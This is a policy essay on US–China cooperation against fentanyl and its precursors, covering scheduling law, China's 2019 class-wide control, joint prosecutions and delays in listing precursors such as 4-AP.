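# US–China cooperation on fentanyl precursors, and what it suggests about AI risks the two countries weigh differently

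## Fentanyl, its precursors and who bears the harm

Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid about 100 times as potent as morphine. The Belgian pharmacologist Paul Janssen first made it around 1960, and hospitals worldwide use it in anaesthesia and for severe pain. In the United States, fentanyl became the leading cause of overdose deaths in 2016. Most of the illicit supply now comes from laboratories in Mexico, which buy many of their chemicals from firms in China, where few people take the drug. For almost a decade, American presidents have asked Beijing to police a trade that kills Americans but does little harm in China, and Beijing has sometimes helped and sometimes refused.

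American officials group fentanyl with other dangers that they need China's help to address. In August 2023 the US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, named it alongside artificial intelligence and climate change, according to *Against fentanyl scourge, US and China have good reason to join forces*, a newspaper article published that November by the Peking University political economist Zha Daojiong. The two countries have negotiated over fentanyl several times, and those negotiations can be checked against a long record of laws, seizures and death counts.

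### The drug and the chemicals behind it

Fentanyl is so potent that it is traded in small quantities. Two milligrams, equal to 10 to 15 grains of table salt, can kill, according to the White House's *Designating Fentanyl as a Weapon of Mass Destruction* (2025), an executive order Donald Trump signed that December. A kilogram therefore contains 500,000 potentially lethal doses. Customs officers trying to stop illicit fentanyl have to find parcels among large volumes of container traffic. Legal production is also small. *Controlling Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025), a State Council Information Office white paper setting out the Chinese government's position, reports that China's licensed manufacturers made less than 85 kilograms of fentanyl-type active ingredient in 2023.

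Chemists can also alter the fentanyl molecule slightly to make a compound with similar or stronger effects. If a law bans drugs by name, each new compound stays legal until it is listed. Fentanyl and the compounds that share its core chemical structure are known as fentanyl-related substances. The US Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026) reports that by April 2026 the International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), the expert body that monitors compliance with the UN drug treaties, knew of 183 such substances with no legitimate use. The UN's drugs office thinks laboratories could make thousands.

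A precursor is a chemical used to make a drug, and many precursors have legal industrial uses. Heroin is made from poppies, which grow in fields that satellites can photograph, but fentanyl is made from purchased chemicals, so a government that wants to cut the supply at its origin has to target those chemicals. However, producers can substitute one precursor for another. In March 2017 the UN put two fentanyl precursors under international control, and China controlled the same two within the year. According to the State Council Information Office, traffickers then turned to five others. The international list had grown to seven by May 2026, and Chinese officials were already discussing the diversion of unlisted chemicals, according to a report by Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, on a June press conference.

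### From Chinese sellers to American users

Sellers in China used to ship finished fentanyl directly to the United States. According to the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), 97 per cent of the high-purity fentanyl seized from US-bound shipments in 2016 and 2017 came from China. After China put the whole class of fentanyl drugs under control in 2019, direct shipments almost stopped and production for the American market moved to Mexico.

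The supply chain now has more steps. A firm or broker in China finds buyers, often online, and ships them precursors or pill presses. Mexican criminal organisations make the fentanyl, smugglers carry it over the border, dealers sell it, and launderers, including Chinese networks, move the money. In their March 2026 threat assessment, US intelligence agencies named India, alongside China, as a primary source of precursors and pill-pressing equipment.

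*China's Role in America's Fentanyl Crisis* (Liu, 2026), a statement for a House subcommittee by a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, attributes the problem to a subset of firms, brokers, shippers and money launderers who exploit a huge chemical industry. The State Department has said that it has no evidence that the Chinese government directs the shipments. But the government sets the laws those firms trade under and decides how strictly to enforce them.

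### Listing a chemical and enforcing the list

The international rules rest on two treaties. The 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs covers the drugs themselves, and fentanyl has been on its lists since 1964. The 1988 UN convention against illicit traffic extends control to the chemicals used to make drugs. Scheduling means placing a substance on a legal list that restricts its production, sale and export. The World Health Organization and the International Narcotics Control Board (INCB) make findings and recommendations, the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs decides, and each state then writes the result into its own law. *Synthetic opioids management in Sino–American relations*, a 2025 journal article by Zha, explains that states campaign for the listings they want.

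That last step can take a while. The UN added its two most recent fentanyl precursors in 2024, but China's own listing of them did not take effect until 20 July 2025.

Once China schedules a precursor, handling it requires several permits. For the most tightly controlled category, a provincial government must approve anyone who makes or sells the chemical, provincial police must approve purchases, and city police must approve transport. Before an export, the Ministry of Public Security asks the importing country's authorities, through an online system run by the INCB, whether the transaction is legitimate. The Ministry of Commerce issues an export permit only after a satisfactory answer, and customs officers require the permit before clearing the goods. China also has a narrower tool, export licence control, which requires firms to get a government permit to ship a listed chemical to named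 countries but can leave the chemical unrestricted inside China.

These controls don't apply to a non-scheduled precursor, one that is on no control list. Selling it is usually legal even if a drug laboratory could use it. In March 2025 the State Department complained that China had "in many instances not acted against companies selling non-scheduled" precursors, and it called Chinese enforcement "uneven and opaque". Part of that complaint is about the list rather than enforcement, because police who catch a firm selling an unlisted chemical may have little to charge it with.

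To see what happens after a chemical is listed, Liu suggests looking for refused export licences, customs seizures, investigations, prosecutions, closed firms, deleted advertisements and blocked payments. China publishes some of this information, but in a form that is hard to use. In 2025 Chinese police solved 152 cases of trafficking in drug-making materials, arrested 126 suspects and seized 550.6 tonnes of precursor chemicals, according to *2025年中国毒情形势报告* (2026), the annual drug report of the China National Narcotics Control Commission (NNCC). The NNCC coordinates drug policy across the ministries. In the same year police arrested 41,000 people for drug crimes of all kinds. The NNCC does not divide the precursor cases by drug, so an outsider cannot tell how many, if any, involved fentanyl.

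Precursor trafficking would be somewhat difficult to stop even if the government were fully willing. China leads the world in chemical sales, and the industry that traffickers buy from also supplies makers of medicines, farm chemicals, plastics, textiles and electronics. A drum of precursor bound for a cartel looks the same as one bound for a pharmaceutical company, and the seller may not know which it is, or may prefer not to ask. China controls licensed fentanyl medicines tightly. It allows five companies to make them, three national wholesalers to distribute them and one firm to export them, and hospitals keep them in cabinets with two locks and two keyholders. The government reports that none has gone missing. Applying such strict controls to the whole chemical industry would make it unable to function.

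Chinese regulators face the same dilemma at home. According to *管得住、打得掉、不反弹*, a report by the state news agency Xinhua (Cheng and Liu, 2026), in June 2026 they scheduled tiletamine, an anaesthetic that illicit workshops had been adding to e-cigarettes, but exempted the veterinary form and left it to the rules for veterinary prescriptions. Every such exemption allows a legal trade to continue but leaves a gap that someone could exploit.

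### One drug, two views of the danger

Asymmetric threat perception means that two states face the same problem but one considers it far more dangerous to itself than the other does. The term refers to what governments believe and act on. Their beliefs usually follow the harm but do not have to track it closely, and American beliefs have not tracked it closely.

Drug overdoses of all kinds killed 107,941 Americans in 2022, the worst year on record. Synthetic opioids, mostly fentanyl and related drugs, killed 77,695 in the twelve months to June 2023. In 2023, Zha described fentanyl as the leading cause of death for Americans aged 18 to 45.

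The legal instruments that presidents have used give a fair idea of where fentanyl ranks among US national security concerns, though there is no official ranking. In February 2025 Trump extended a national emergency to cover China's alleged failure to stop precursor suppliers and money launderers. On 15 December 2025 he designated illicit fentanyl and its core precursor chemicals as weapons of mass destruction, a label normally used for nuclear, biological and chemical arms. He told the Attorney General to seek heavier sentences, the Treasury and State Departments to act against assets and banks, and the Secretary of Homeland Security to trace smuggling networks with intelligence tools meant for weapons proliferation. The Secretary of War and the Attorney General were to consider whether the threat warranted military resources for law enforcement. In *Fentanyl Designated a Weapon of Mass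 Destruction*, the head of the DEA, Cole (2025), called the drug "a mass-casualty threat, not a routine narcotics case".

*Trump Labels Fentanyl ‘Weapon of Mass Destruction’* (Human Rights Watch, 2025) warns that the designation could enable militarised policing and argues that overdoses need a public health response. An expert consulted by PolitiFact (2025) thought the order would mainly help the administration rally support for military action. The funding looks less military than the label suggests. For 2026, Congress directed at least $150 million to countering the trade in fentanyl, its precursors and other synthetic drugs, compared with $125 million two years earlier.

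The United States also chose an odd time to designate fentanyl a weapon of mass destruction. It did so at the end of 2025, a year in which synthetic opioids killed about 37,393 Americans, 52 per cent fewer than at the peak. If the US government can grow more alarmed while deaths fall by half, China cannot count on falling deaths to take fentanyl off the agenda.

The Chinese figures are far lower. At the end of 2025 China had 658,000 registered drug users, or 0.047 per cent of the population, down 11.9 per cent in a year. Methamphetamine accounted for 296,000 of them, opioids for 178,000, ketamine for 29,000 and cannabis for 15,000. The true number of users must be higher, because registers miss people. For comparison, US overdose deaths in 2022 equalled about one in six of China's registered users. The China National Narcotics Control Commission gives no figure for overdose deaths, and the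 word fentanyl does not appear in its report on the year. Officials did mention fentanyl at the press conference that launched the report, when discussing chemical controls and cooperation with the United States.

Chinese authorities worry about drugs from closer to home. Most of the drugs that Chinese police seize come from abroad, and in 2025 over nine tenths of those foreign drugs, 18.7 tonnes, came from the Golden Triangle, the border region of Myanmar, Laos and Thailand. Across East and South-East Asia, methamphetamine seizures reached 349 tonnes in 2025, five times the level of a decade before, and ketamine seizures nearly tripled to 52.5 tonnes, according to the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC, 2026).

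The other worry is teenage drug use. Etomidate, a hospital anaesthetic that dealers mix into vaping liquid, has overtaken heroin as China's second most abused drug, and adolescents are now the main users of new drugs, as a Supreme People's Court official said in Global Times' *Adolescents emerge as primary group abusing new drugs and non-scheduled addictive substances* (2026). As police cracked down on etomidate, the abuse of other substances spread. In 2025 police recorded 92,000 cases of people abusing uncontrolled substances, chiefly laughing gas and tiletamine, 43,000 more than the year before. Chinese officials have therefore seen at home how quickly a drug market shifts to substances that the law does not yet control.

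Etomidate also shows how China enforces its drug laws when the victims are Chinese. The government scheduled it in the second half of 2023. Court cases over new types of drug then rose from about 4,000 in 2023 to about 14,000 the next year, according to Supreme People's Court figures in Huanqiu's *隐蔽性强、手段智能化……新型毒品犯罪呈现五大特点*. In 2025, the number of people police caught using etomidate fell by half. By comparison, the precursor cases involved 126 suspects in a year. The comparison is rough, since a street dealer is much easier to catch than an exporter with a false customs declaration, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that priorities partly explain it.

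The Chinese government openly acknowledges that the harm is uneven. The State Council Information Office wrote in a March 2025 white paper that the harm from fentanyl-related substances in China "is limited", and presented the country's controls as a precaution at home and a responsibility to other countries. It attributed the "serious social issues in some countries" to a loss of control over the availability of fentanyl. Chinese officials have been more direct about blame elsewhere, arguing that the core problem is American demand and not supply, according to the Congressional Research Service's summary of their position. On the day the white paper came out, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson accused the United States of "smearing and scapegoating China" (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on China Releasing the White Paper*, 2025).

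The argument about demand has considerable merit. Liu, who is no defender of Beijing, lists American overprescription, gaps in treatment, cartel production and domestic dealers among the causes, and says that China did not cause the crisis. Her other claim can also be true, that Chinese industrial and financial networks helped create the conditions in which illicit fentanyl could grow so large. American demand for opioids is little evidence of whether fewer people would have died if the precursors had been harder to buy. Finding the root cause may help assign blame, but it doesn't identify who is in a position to cut the supply.

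### The case that the asymmetry is overstated

China has a worse history with opioids than most countries. The white paper refers to "wounds that are still keenly felt by the people", and the government works to keep people aware of this history. Its 2025 anti-drug campaign included a joint exhibition by ten museums on Lin Zexu, the imperial official who destroyed British merchants' opium in 1839, which helped bring on the First Opium War. China's drug laws are correspondingly severe. It controls 412 non-medicinal drugs by name and three more groups as whole classes. Of the 133,000 defendants its courts sentenced for drug offences between 2023 and 2025, one in five got five years or more, about 13 percentage points above the rate for crime in general.

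This shows that no Chinese government can risk looking soft on drugs, but not that Beijing fears fentanyl. The history China remembers is of foreigners selling opium to the Chinese, and its harsh penalties fall mostly on people who sell or use drugs in China. A firm that ships an unlisted chemical to Mexico neither repeats that history nor incurs those penalties. Strictness at home may even widen the asymmetry, because the better it works, the less reason Chinese officials have to see fentanyl as their own problem.

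Zha's argument would matter more, if it is right. The Chinese embassy in Washington, answering sanctions in 2023, described China's help as "guided by the humanitarian spirit". Zha replied that stopping newly identified precursors was better understood as "a pre-emption of the same ill fate falling on their own society". He reasoned that illicit drug markets are resilient and spread, so a country that controls these chemicals early is protecting itself. The distinction is important because a government can withdraw a favour when relations sour, but it would harm its own people by withdrawing controls that protect them.

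In his 2025 article, Zha adds that China already has a synthetic-opioid problem, contrary to what foreigners assume. His evidence is stronger on production than on use. He cites a study of 341 closed criminal cases over the supply of new synthetic drugs between 2012 and 2017. Fentanyl was one of the three main groups of drugs, producers worked in farmhouses and rented flats, and some of the output went abroad. On use, he cites only fourteen cases among drug users in Beijing between 2005 and 2009. He calls such statistics scarce and suggests that they may have stopped appearing because responsibility for tracking cases moved from one institution to another. The missing data could hide wider use, but the evidence he cites is far from showing an epidemic.

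The argument about future harm is stronger. Afghanistan's 2022 ban on opium removed most of a harvest of more than 6,000 tonnes from the world market, and traffickers seem to be filling the gap with fentanyls and newer synthetic opioids such as nitazenes. UN News (2026) reported that UN officials worry these drugs could permanently replace heroin. That shift could harm China, which has 178,000 registered opioid users. China has scheduled nitazenes as a class, which suggests its government takes the risk seriously. The pressure to switch is probably weaker in China's part of Asia, however, because opium production in neighbouring Myanmar rose from 420 tonnes in 2021 to more than 1,000 in 2025. Dealers who supply Chinese users therefore have less need of a substitute than those who relied on Afghan heroin.

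Zha's reasoning also fits some controls better than others. When China schedules a precursor, the restriction applies inside the country, so Chinese users benefit along with American ones. An export licence rule for shipments to North America protects people in China only remotely, by shrinking the world market. The more specifically a Chinese measure targets the American problem, the more it looks like the favour the embassy described.

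His history of Chinese drug policy includes cases in which the roles were reversed and China wanted the stricter controls. While North American governments were legalising cannabis, Chinese customs officers were seizing it from travellers, many of them students returning home. The NNCC reported 268 cases from that region in its 2019 edition. Ketamine is the closer parallel. Doctors use it as an anaesthetic, but its abuse rose dramatically in China and neighbouring countries from the 1990s. China spent a decade asking the UN to put it under the strictest international controls, but the proposal failed in 2015.

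## The 2019 decision to control all fentanyl-type drugs

In October 2015, China added acetylfentanyl and five similar compounds to its list of controlled non-medical drugs. These were variants of fentanyl, which was already on an older list of narcotics. China added four more variants in March 2017 and another two in September 2018. Together with the 13 fentanyl-type compounds on the older list, that made 25, which the State Council Information Office says was more than the UN controlled at the time. American officials wanted China to control the whole family at once, including variants that nobody had made yet, instead of adding compounds by name. Xi Jinping agreed to this approach, called class-wide scheduling, in December 2018.

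### Why naming compounds one at a time failed

Officials can't ban a compound by name until they know it exists. A new variant has to turn up, a laboratory has to identify it, and the authorities have to decide to list it and set an effective date. Meanwhile, chemists can prepare the next variant. China's three rounds of listings, about a year and a half apart, together added twelve of the thousands of possible compounds.

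The individual bans worked on the compounds they named. DEA data showed that when China banned a variant, American seizures of that variant fell (Mcneil and Kinetz, 2019, *China to regulate all fentanyl drugs as controlled substance*). So at least some Chinese sellers were changing their products to stay within Chinese law. Such sellers are easier to influence than ordinary smugglers, because a change in the law changes what they sell. But after each ban, they could still switch to other products that remained legal.

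The gap also caused trouble between the two countries' law enforcement agencies. In 2017 and 2018 the US Justice Department indicted the alleged heads of three opioid networks in China. Liu Yuejin, vice-commissioner of the NNCC, complained that Washington had not told Beijing beforehand, and said China had not found that the suspects broke any Chinese law. Under the old lists, a US indictment and a Chinese refusal to prosecute could both be legally correct, because a compound could be illegal to import into the United States but legal to export from China.

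The United States had dealt with the same problem at home on 6 February 2018 by temporarily placing all fentanyl-related substances in schedule I, its strictest legal category. *Chemical Names of Previously Controlled Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2019), from the Drug Enforcement Administration, describes the order. The State Council Information Office's claim that China was "the first country in the world" to control the whole class is therefore hard to accept without qualification. Its white paper defends the claim by describing China's policy as sounder, stricter and broader than the temporary scheduling used elsewhere. The American order was indeed temporary, but Washington was asking Beijing for something close to what it had done itself ten months before.

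### From early requests to the dinner in Buenos Aires

Illicit fentanyl began reaching the United States from China on a large scale in about 2013 and 2014, during Barack Obama's second term. In the podcast interview *The fentanyl pipeline and China's role in the US opioid crisis* (Felbab-Brown and Dews, 2024), Vanda Felbab-Brown, who studies illicit economies at the Brookings Institution think tank, says that drug cooperation struggled even though the two governments were then trying to stay on friendly terms. Relations worsened in Obama's last years and fell much further under Donald Trump. Yet China made its largest concession on fentanyl in the middle of Trump's trade war, so good relations alone can't explain it.

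The Americans were asking for a large legal change. China, like most countries, scheduled drugs by their exact molecular formula, and Felbab-Brown points out that it had to change its laws before it could schedule a whole class of drugs.

American pressure increased in the autumn of 2018. At a House hearing in September, the Republican subcommittee chairman Chris Smith contrasted Beijing's crackdowns on dissent and labour unions with its incremental approach to opioid manufacturers. "Are they really working with us?" he asked, as The Washington Times (2018) reported. A week before the November midterm elections, seven members of Congress flew to China with instructions from the administration, which wanted them to prepare the ground for Trump. They also discussed trade, but Senator Lamar Alexander told The Washington Times that every meeting, including the one with Premier Li Keqiang, began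 with a request to make all forms of fentanyl illegal.

Trump and Xi met for dinner on 1 December 2018, after the G20 summit in Buenos Aires. The White House statement mentioned fentanyl before trade and called Xi's promise on the drug "a wonderful humanitarian gesture". Trump agreed to leave tariffs on $200 billion of Chinese goods at 10 per cent instead of raising them to 25 per cent on 1 January, and China agreed to buy a "very substantial" amount of American farm, energy and industrial products. The two sides gave themselves 90 days to negotiate over technology transfer, intellectual property and other disputes. If they failed, the tariff increase would go ahead. Both governments declared the meeting a success, according to Pacific Forum's *A Deal is Struck in Buenos Aires* (2019).

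The two governments described the fentanyl promise differently. The White House said that Xi had agreed to make fentanyl a controlled substance, which it already was, and that people selling it to the United States would face China's maximum penalty. China's Foreign Ministry was more precise about the drugs, saying in a statement quoted by the Florida television station WPTV that China had decided to schedule "the entire category of fentanyl-type substances" and would start revising its laws. Euronews (2018) noted that the ministry did not announce the penalties that sellers might face. Caixin Global's *Xi Pledges to Control Drug That Killed 29,000 Americans Last Year* (2018) contrasted the American announcement with a more cautious statement from Foreign Minister Wang Yi about strengthening anti-drug cooperation. The White House also listed the drug promise and the tariff truce in one document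 without saying whether either was a condition of the other.

China kept the promise within five months. On 1 April 2019 the Ministry of Public Security and two health regulators announced the class-wide control, which took effect on 1 May. Liu Yuejin said it would "completely block the loopholes" that let offenders escape punishment by changing a few atoms. He said the Americans had been worried about all the variants, and "it has all been resolved" (BSS/AFP, *China lists fentanyl as controlled substance in US gesture*, 2019).

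### What the definition covers and what it leaves out

The rule works by comparison with fentanyl. The fentanyl molecule has a central ring, known as the piperidine ring, with other groups of atoms attached. The announcement, which the UN drugs office summarised in UNODC's *China* (2019), lists four kinds of change that leave a compound under control:

- a different acyl group in place of the propionyl group;
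- any other single aromatic ring in place of the phenyl group;
- an addition to the piperidine ring from a specified set of chemical groups;
- any other group in place of the phenethyl group, except a hydrogen atom.

A compound that differs from fentanyl in one or more of these ways is controlled, even if no one has ever made it. A police laboratory works out the compound's structure and checks it against the definition. Sellers can no longer avoid the controls by changing any or all of the four groups within these limits. To make an uncontrolled drug, a chemist has to find a structure outside the fentanyl family, which is much harder than altering a molecule already known to work. The compounds China had listed earlier stayed on their original lists, so the rules for hospitals and licensed manufacturers didn't change.

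The definition does not cover opioids with a different core, such as the nitazenes, which China had to control separately. It also leaves out most precursors, which usually lack some part of the finished molecule and so tend not to meet a definition based on resemblance to fentanyl. For example, the exception for a hydrogen atom leaves out norfentanyl, which regulators treat as a precursor. UN member states did not put norfentanyl under international control until March 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service, and China's control took effect in September 2024, according to Liu.

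When the class rule took effect, China controlled only two fentanyl precursors, both since February 2018. Robert Lighthizer, Trump's trade representative, had pressed Beijing to schedule the whole class of synthetic opioids together with their precursors, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Conduit Street's *China Bans All Fentanyl Variants to Help Stem Tide of Drugs* (2019). China therefore granted his request on fentanyl drugs in full but very little of what he had asked for on precursors. In its threat assessment of November 2018, the Drug Enforcement Administration (2018) had predicted that traffickers with trained chemists would find ways around the two precursor controls, as they had with methamphetamine.

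### The end of direct shipments

The DEA found that 97 per cent of high-purity fentanyl seizures in 2016 and 2017 came from China, but nobody knew China's share of all the fentanyl that Americans used. According to the agency's 2018 assessment, parcels posted from China weighed less than 700 grams on average and could be over 90 per cent pure, while loads from Mexico were far heavier but averaged less than 10 per cent purity. Customs officers seized 524 kilograms at crossings on the Mexican border in 2017, which at that purity would have contained less than about 52 kilograms of actual fentanyl.

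Because of these differences, the DEA said it could not determine which country was the greater direct supplier. Mexican traffickers were also buying finished fentanyl from China, diluting it and smuggling it north, so some of the fentanyl arriving from Mexico had been made in China. Felbab-Brown estimates that before the class-wide control, 90 per cent of the fentanyl consumed in the United States came from China, either directly or through Mexico. The DEA's uncertainty is a reason to treat that figure as rough, though it may be right.

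Parcels of fentanyl-type drugs sent directly from China nearly stopped after the 2019 controls. Felbab-Brown reports a very substantial fall within the first year. The DEA still called China the "primary source" in January 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service (2021), though it may have based this largely on seizures from before the rule. In July 2022 Kemp Chester, an adviser in the White House drug policy office, told the Senate that direct shipments had gone "down to almost zero". The State Department reported in March 2025 that "almost no fentanyl or fentanyl analogues" had been detected entering directly from China since the 2019 controls, according to the Congressional Research Service.

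The American testimony is fairly strong evidence, because the same officials were accusing China of failing to control the trade and would have had good reason to publicise a flow of Chinese parcels. They can only count what they detect, though, and some parcels surely got through. The Chinese government's statement that it has found no case of anyone smuggling fentanyl-related substances abroad since the rule took effect is weaker evidence, since Liu Yuejin was still insisting on the day of the announcement that China "cannot be the main source for the United States". The disappearance of the parcels is a reason to doubt him, because a new Chinese law could hardly have ended a trade that came mostly from somewhere else.

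The class rule was probably not the only reason direct shipments fell. *China and synthetic drugs*, a 2022 Brookings article by Felbab-Brown, attributes the deterrent effect to the scheduling combined with stricter monitoring of the mail. Production in Mexico was also growing before the rule. Seizures at the Mexican border had more than doubled between 2016 and 2017, and in November 2017 a Mexican army patrol found a fentanyl laboratory in Sinaloa. The rule may therefore have sped up a shift that had already begun. But a gradual move to Mexico would not by itself explain why direct shipments fell almost to nothing, and sellers who had responded to each earlier ban had good reason to respond to this one.

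Only one supply route ended. According to the Brookings article, the scheduling did not stem the flow of fentanyl to the United States, as production moved to Mexico.

### The trial in Hebei

The most visible joint police case from this period began in 2017, before the class rule existed, when the US Department of Homeland Security gave Chinese police a tip about an online drug vendor who used the name Diana. The police traced her to a ring in Xingtai, in northern China's Hebei province, that ran a secret laboratory and shipped drugs to the United States and other countries. According to AP's *China Sentences 9 Fentanyl Dealers After US Tip* (2019), the ring resembled a small business, with contract manufacturing, online marketing and sales staff who spoke passable English. Police detained more than 20 people and found 11.9 kilograms of fentanyl, along with 19.1 kilograms of other drugs.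 By the White House's measure, the fentanyl was enough for almost six million potentially lethal doses.

Nine defendants pleaded guilty at a public trial in September 2018, with American law enforcement officials watching, according to Zhuang in the South China Morning Post. The court sentenced them on 7 November 2019. Liu Yong, who had made more than 11.5 kilograms of fentanyl, received a death sentence with a two-year reprieve, which Chinese courts almost always commute to life in prison. Two others received life sentences, and the remaining six got between six months and ten years.

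Chinese police also sent information to the United States, identifying more than 50 people there who had tried to buy from the ring. Those names led to more than 25 American investigations and, by the sentencing, three major arrests and indictments in New York and Oregon. Yu Haibin of the NNCC called the case the first successful joint investigation between the two countries, according to DW's *China jails Fentanyl smugglers after US tip* (2019).

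The case shows that Chinese police could act on American intelligence, and that Chinese courts would punish exporters severely even though the buyers were foreigners. It is little evidence of the class rule's effect, because the offences dated from 2017 and the main drug was fentanyl itself, which China already controlled. Chinese officials said they were pursuing two more networks on American intelligence but would not discuss them. Three networks is a small number for an industry that, according to the Brookings article, has at least 160,000 chemical manufacturers and distributors.

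### What Beijing paid and what it got

Controlling the whole class cost China's legal drug industry almost nothing. Only four fentanyl-type drugs are in medical use, and all four were already strictly controlled. Licensed firms made about 85 kilograms of them in 2023, of which less than 10 kilograms was fentanyl itself. China exported under 10 kilograms of fentanyl medicines that year and says it has never exported any to North America. Liu warns that no one has independently verified these figures, but even if the true amounts were several times larger, they would be trivial for a pharmaceutical industry that produces more than two million tons a year.

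The people who did lose business had little influence. Felbab-Brown describes the fentanyl sellers as small networks, often a single family or an individual broker, and says China's most powerful criminal groups do not appear to have been involved. The government had to revise its rules, set thresholds for prosecution and sentencing, and run special police campaigns for three years in a row. Still, controlling fentanyl-type drugs was an easier concession than controlling precursors, which would have put new burdens on legitimate chemical companies.

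In return, Beijing got a delay in a tariff increase, though this can't be credited to fentanyl alone because China had also promised large purchases and negotiations on many American complaints. Beijing also gained some prestige. Felbab-Brown says China prides itself on being the world's toughest drug enforcer, and Liu Yuejin presented the new rule as a contribution to global drug control made with "China's wisdom and power".

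In August 2019, three months after the rule took effect, Trump publicly attacked Xi for failing to do more about opioids. According to Felbab-Brown, Beijing had expected the United States to reduce its tariffs in exchange for the scheduling, and was still waiting for the concession it thought it was owed several months into Joe Biden's presidency. This is her interpretation of Chinese expectations, and the White House statement promised only to hold off on a tariff increase. But if she is right, China had made a lasting change to its law in return for a tariff cut that neither government had put in writing. Repealing the law would have made new fentanyl variants legal in China again, so it was easier for China to show displeasure by reducing its other cooperation.

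### Goodwill or pressure

The Chinese government presents the decision as a voluntary precaution. Chinese officials also rejected the idea that the United States was owed anything. *China expands curbs on fentanyl, blames U.S. for its abuse* (Martina, 2019) reports that the government blamed American culture for fentanyl abuse at the April press conference. After the Xingtai sentencing, Yu Haibin said that drug crime "should not be related with the trade war or other political reasons".

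American accounts credit Washington for the decision. The Brookings article says China acted when "faced with intense U.S. diplomacy", and VOA's *Beijing Misleads About Cooperating with US on Fentanyl Crisis* says the decision followed years of such diplomacy. The Congressional Research Service more cautiously describes China as responding "in part" to an American request. The White House itself had called the promise a humanitarian gesture when it praised the summit on the night of the dinner. But by September 2019, its Office of National Drug Control Policy was crediting Trump's firmness for China's commitments (ONDCP, 2019).

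China's explanation, that it acted as a precaution against future harm at home, is partly supported by its record. It was listing fentanyl variants in 2015, well before the trade war, and by 2018 it had listed more of them than the UN required. But this doesn't explain the timing, since China could have taken that precaution at any point in the previous three years. In September 2018 it was still adding compounds two at a time. Less than three months later, at a dinner where Trump held off a tariff increase, Xi agreed to control the whole class. Pressure alone doesn't fully explain the decision either, because American officials had also pressed for controls on precursors and mostly did not get them. Most likely, the two sides struck a bargain in which Beijing chose the American request it could most easily grant. This is issue linkage, in which cooperation on one matter depends on concessions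 or conduct in another. Lighthizer wanted to formalise it by writing China's fentanyl commitments into a trade agreement.

In September 2019 Jim Carroll, the director of the White House drug policy office, travelled to Beijing with the heads of the US customs and postal inspection services to seek further commitments. Chinese officials promised regular law enforcement meetings, quick responses to investigative leads, better drug laboratories, closer tracking of postal shipments and more joint investigations. Carroll's office listed these promises again when it welcomed the Xingtai sentences. Unlike the class rule, which took one decision by China's leaders, keeping the promises depended on Chinese officials cooperating month after month.

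## Stalled enforcement and the suspension of 2022

US customs officers seized 278 pounds of fentanyl in direct shipments from China in 2018, but only 11.58 pounds in the first eight months of 2019. Seizures of fentanyl from Mexico rose from 1,500 pounds in 2018 to more than 2,660 in 2019. *Illicit Fentanyl from China* (Greenwood and Fashola, 2021) collected these figures for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. China's class-wide control took effect on 1 May 2019, so direct shipments must have been falling for months by then. But many of the sellers stayed in business and changed what they sold.

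In March 2021 Matthew Donahue of the DEA said that Chinese traffickers had virtually stopped making fentanyl variants to concentrate on precursors, and described "an unlimited and endless supply" going to Mexico. The chemicals arrived at Pacific ports such as Manzanillo and Lázaro Cárdenas. Chinese brokers in Mexico arranged many of the imports, and the DEA estimated that about 2,000 Chinese nationals did this work in Culiacán, the capital of Sinaloa. Some sellers barely hid who their customers were. According to Brookings, researchers at C4ADS, an American group that investigates illicit networks, found Spanish-language advertisements for uncontrolled precursors that promised to "clear customs in Mexico".

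The new products were also safer to sell, because the class-wide control left out most precursors.

### How one precursor stayed legal until 2024

In 2017, at Washington's request, the UN listed NPP and ANPP, then the precursors most commonly used to make illicit fentanyl. China controlled both in early 2018. Sellers moved to other chemicals, including 4-AP, which was on neither the UN's list nor China's.

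State Department officials called such substitutes "pre-precursors" because they come from earlier in the supply chain. Unlike many of them, 4-AP had no legitimate use, according to Greenwood and Fashola. In August 2021 the United States was still the only country that had scheduled it, and was urging China to do the same.

In October 2021 the United States proposed international control of three fentanyl precursors, 4-AP, boc-4-AP and norfentanyl, and the International Narcotics Control Board endorsed the proposal the following February (UN Information Service, 2022). The UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs voted unanimously on 16 March 2022 to control them. The vote obliged treaty members to pass national controls, according to the White House's *At Urging of U.S., UN Commission Acts Against Precursor Chemicals* (2022). The decision came into force on 23 November 2022, the date given that June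 in UNODC's *CND decision on international control of brorphine and metonitazene enters into force* (2022).

China took much longer. In June 2023 its government said it was "in the process of scheduling" three more precursors but gave no details, according to the Congressional Research Service. Exovera's *China Imposes Controls on Three Fentanyl Precursors* reports that the Ministry of Public Security and five other agencies issued a notice on 2 August 2024, and that the controls applied from 1 September. By then, more than six years had passed since China's first precursor controls gave sellers a reason to switch to 4-AP. For the last 21 months of that period, the UN decision was in force but China had not carried it out.

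Reactions to the new rules in 2024 were mixed. In a White House statement (2024), Rahul Gupta, President Biden's drug policy director, described them as China's third major scheduling action since the two countries had resumed cooperation. NPR (2024) reported that John Coyne of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute called them "little more than a public-relations stunt" because so many other usable chemicals remained unregulated. According to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, online vendors in China began marketing alternatives.

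Coyne's judgement seems too harsh. Amanda Liskamm of the US Justice Department told a House subcommittee in January 2021 that when China controls a drug or precursor, "we see a significant drop" in its illicit use in the United States. That fits the earlier pattern with fentanyl variants, where each ban worked against the compound it named. A new listing disrupts the trade while sellers find and market a substitute. Sellers of 4-AP had years of legal trade before they needed to look for one.

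Officials often knew about a substitute precursor for years before China controlled it, whereas the delay in controlling fentanyl variants had come from the time needed to discover them. In November 2020, C4ADS published a list of popular precursors that China had not banned, which Greenwood and Fashola later reprinted. China did not control one of them, 1-boc-4-piperidone, until 20 July 2025, more than four and a half years later, according to UNODC (2025).

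### What American officials said was missing

Some kinds of cooperation improved after 2017. American law required advance electronic data on parcels from abroad, and China's compliance rose from 32 per cent in October 2017 to 85 per cent in May 2019, well above the international average. US customs officers regularly shared information with the Ministry of Public Security. In 2020 Beijing allowed the DEA to open offices in Shanghai and Guangzhou. American complaints were mostly about how Chinese officials responded when investigators wanted them to search a particular factory, explain a bank account or charge a suspect.

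Greenwood and Fashola report that Chinese regulators often delayed American requests to inspect suspected production sites by several days, which gave illegal operations time to clean up or leave.

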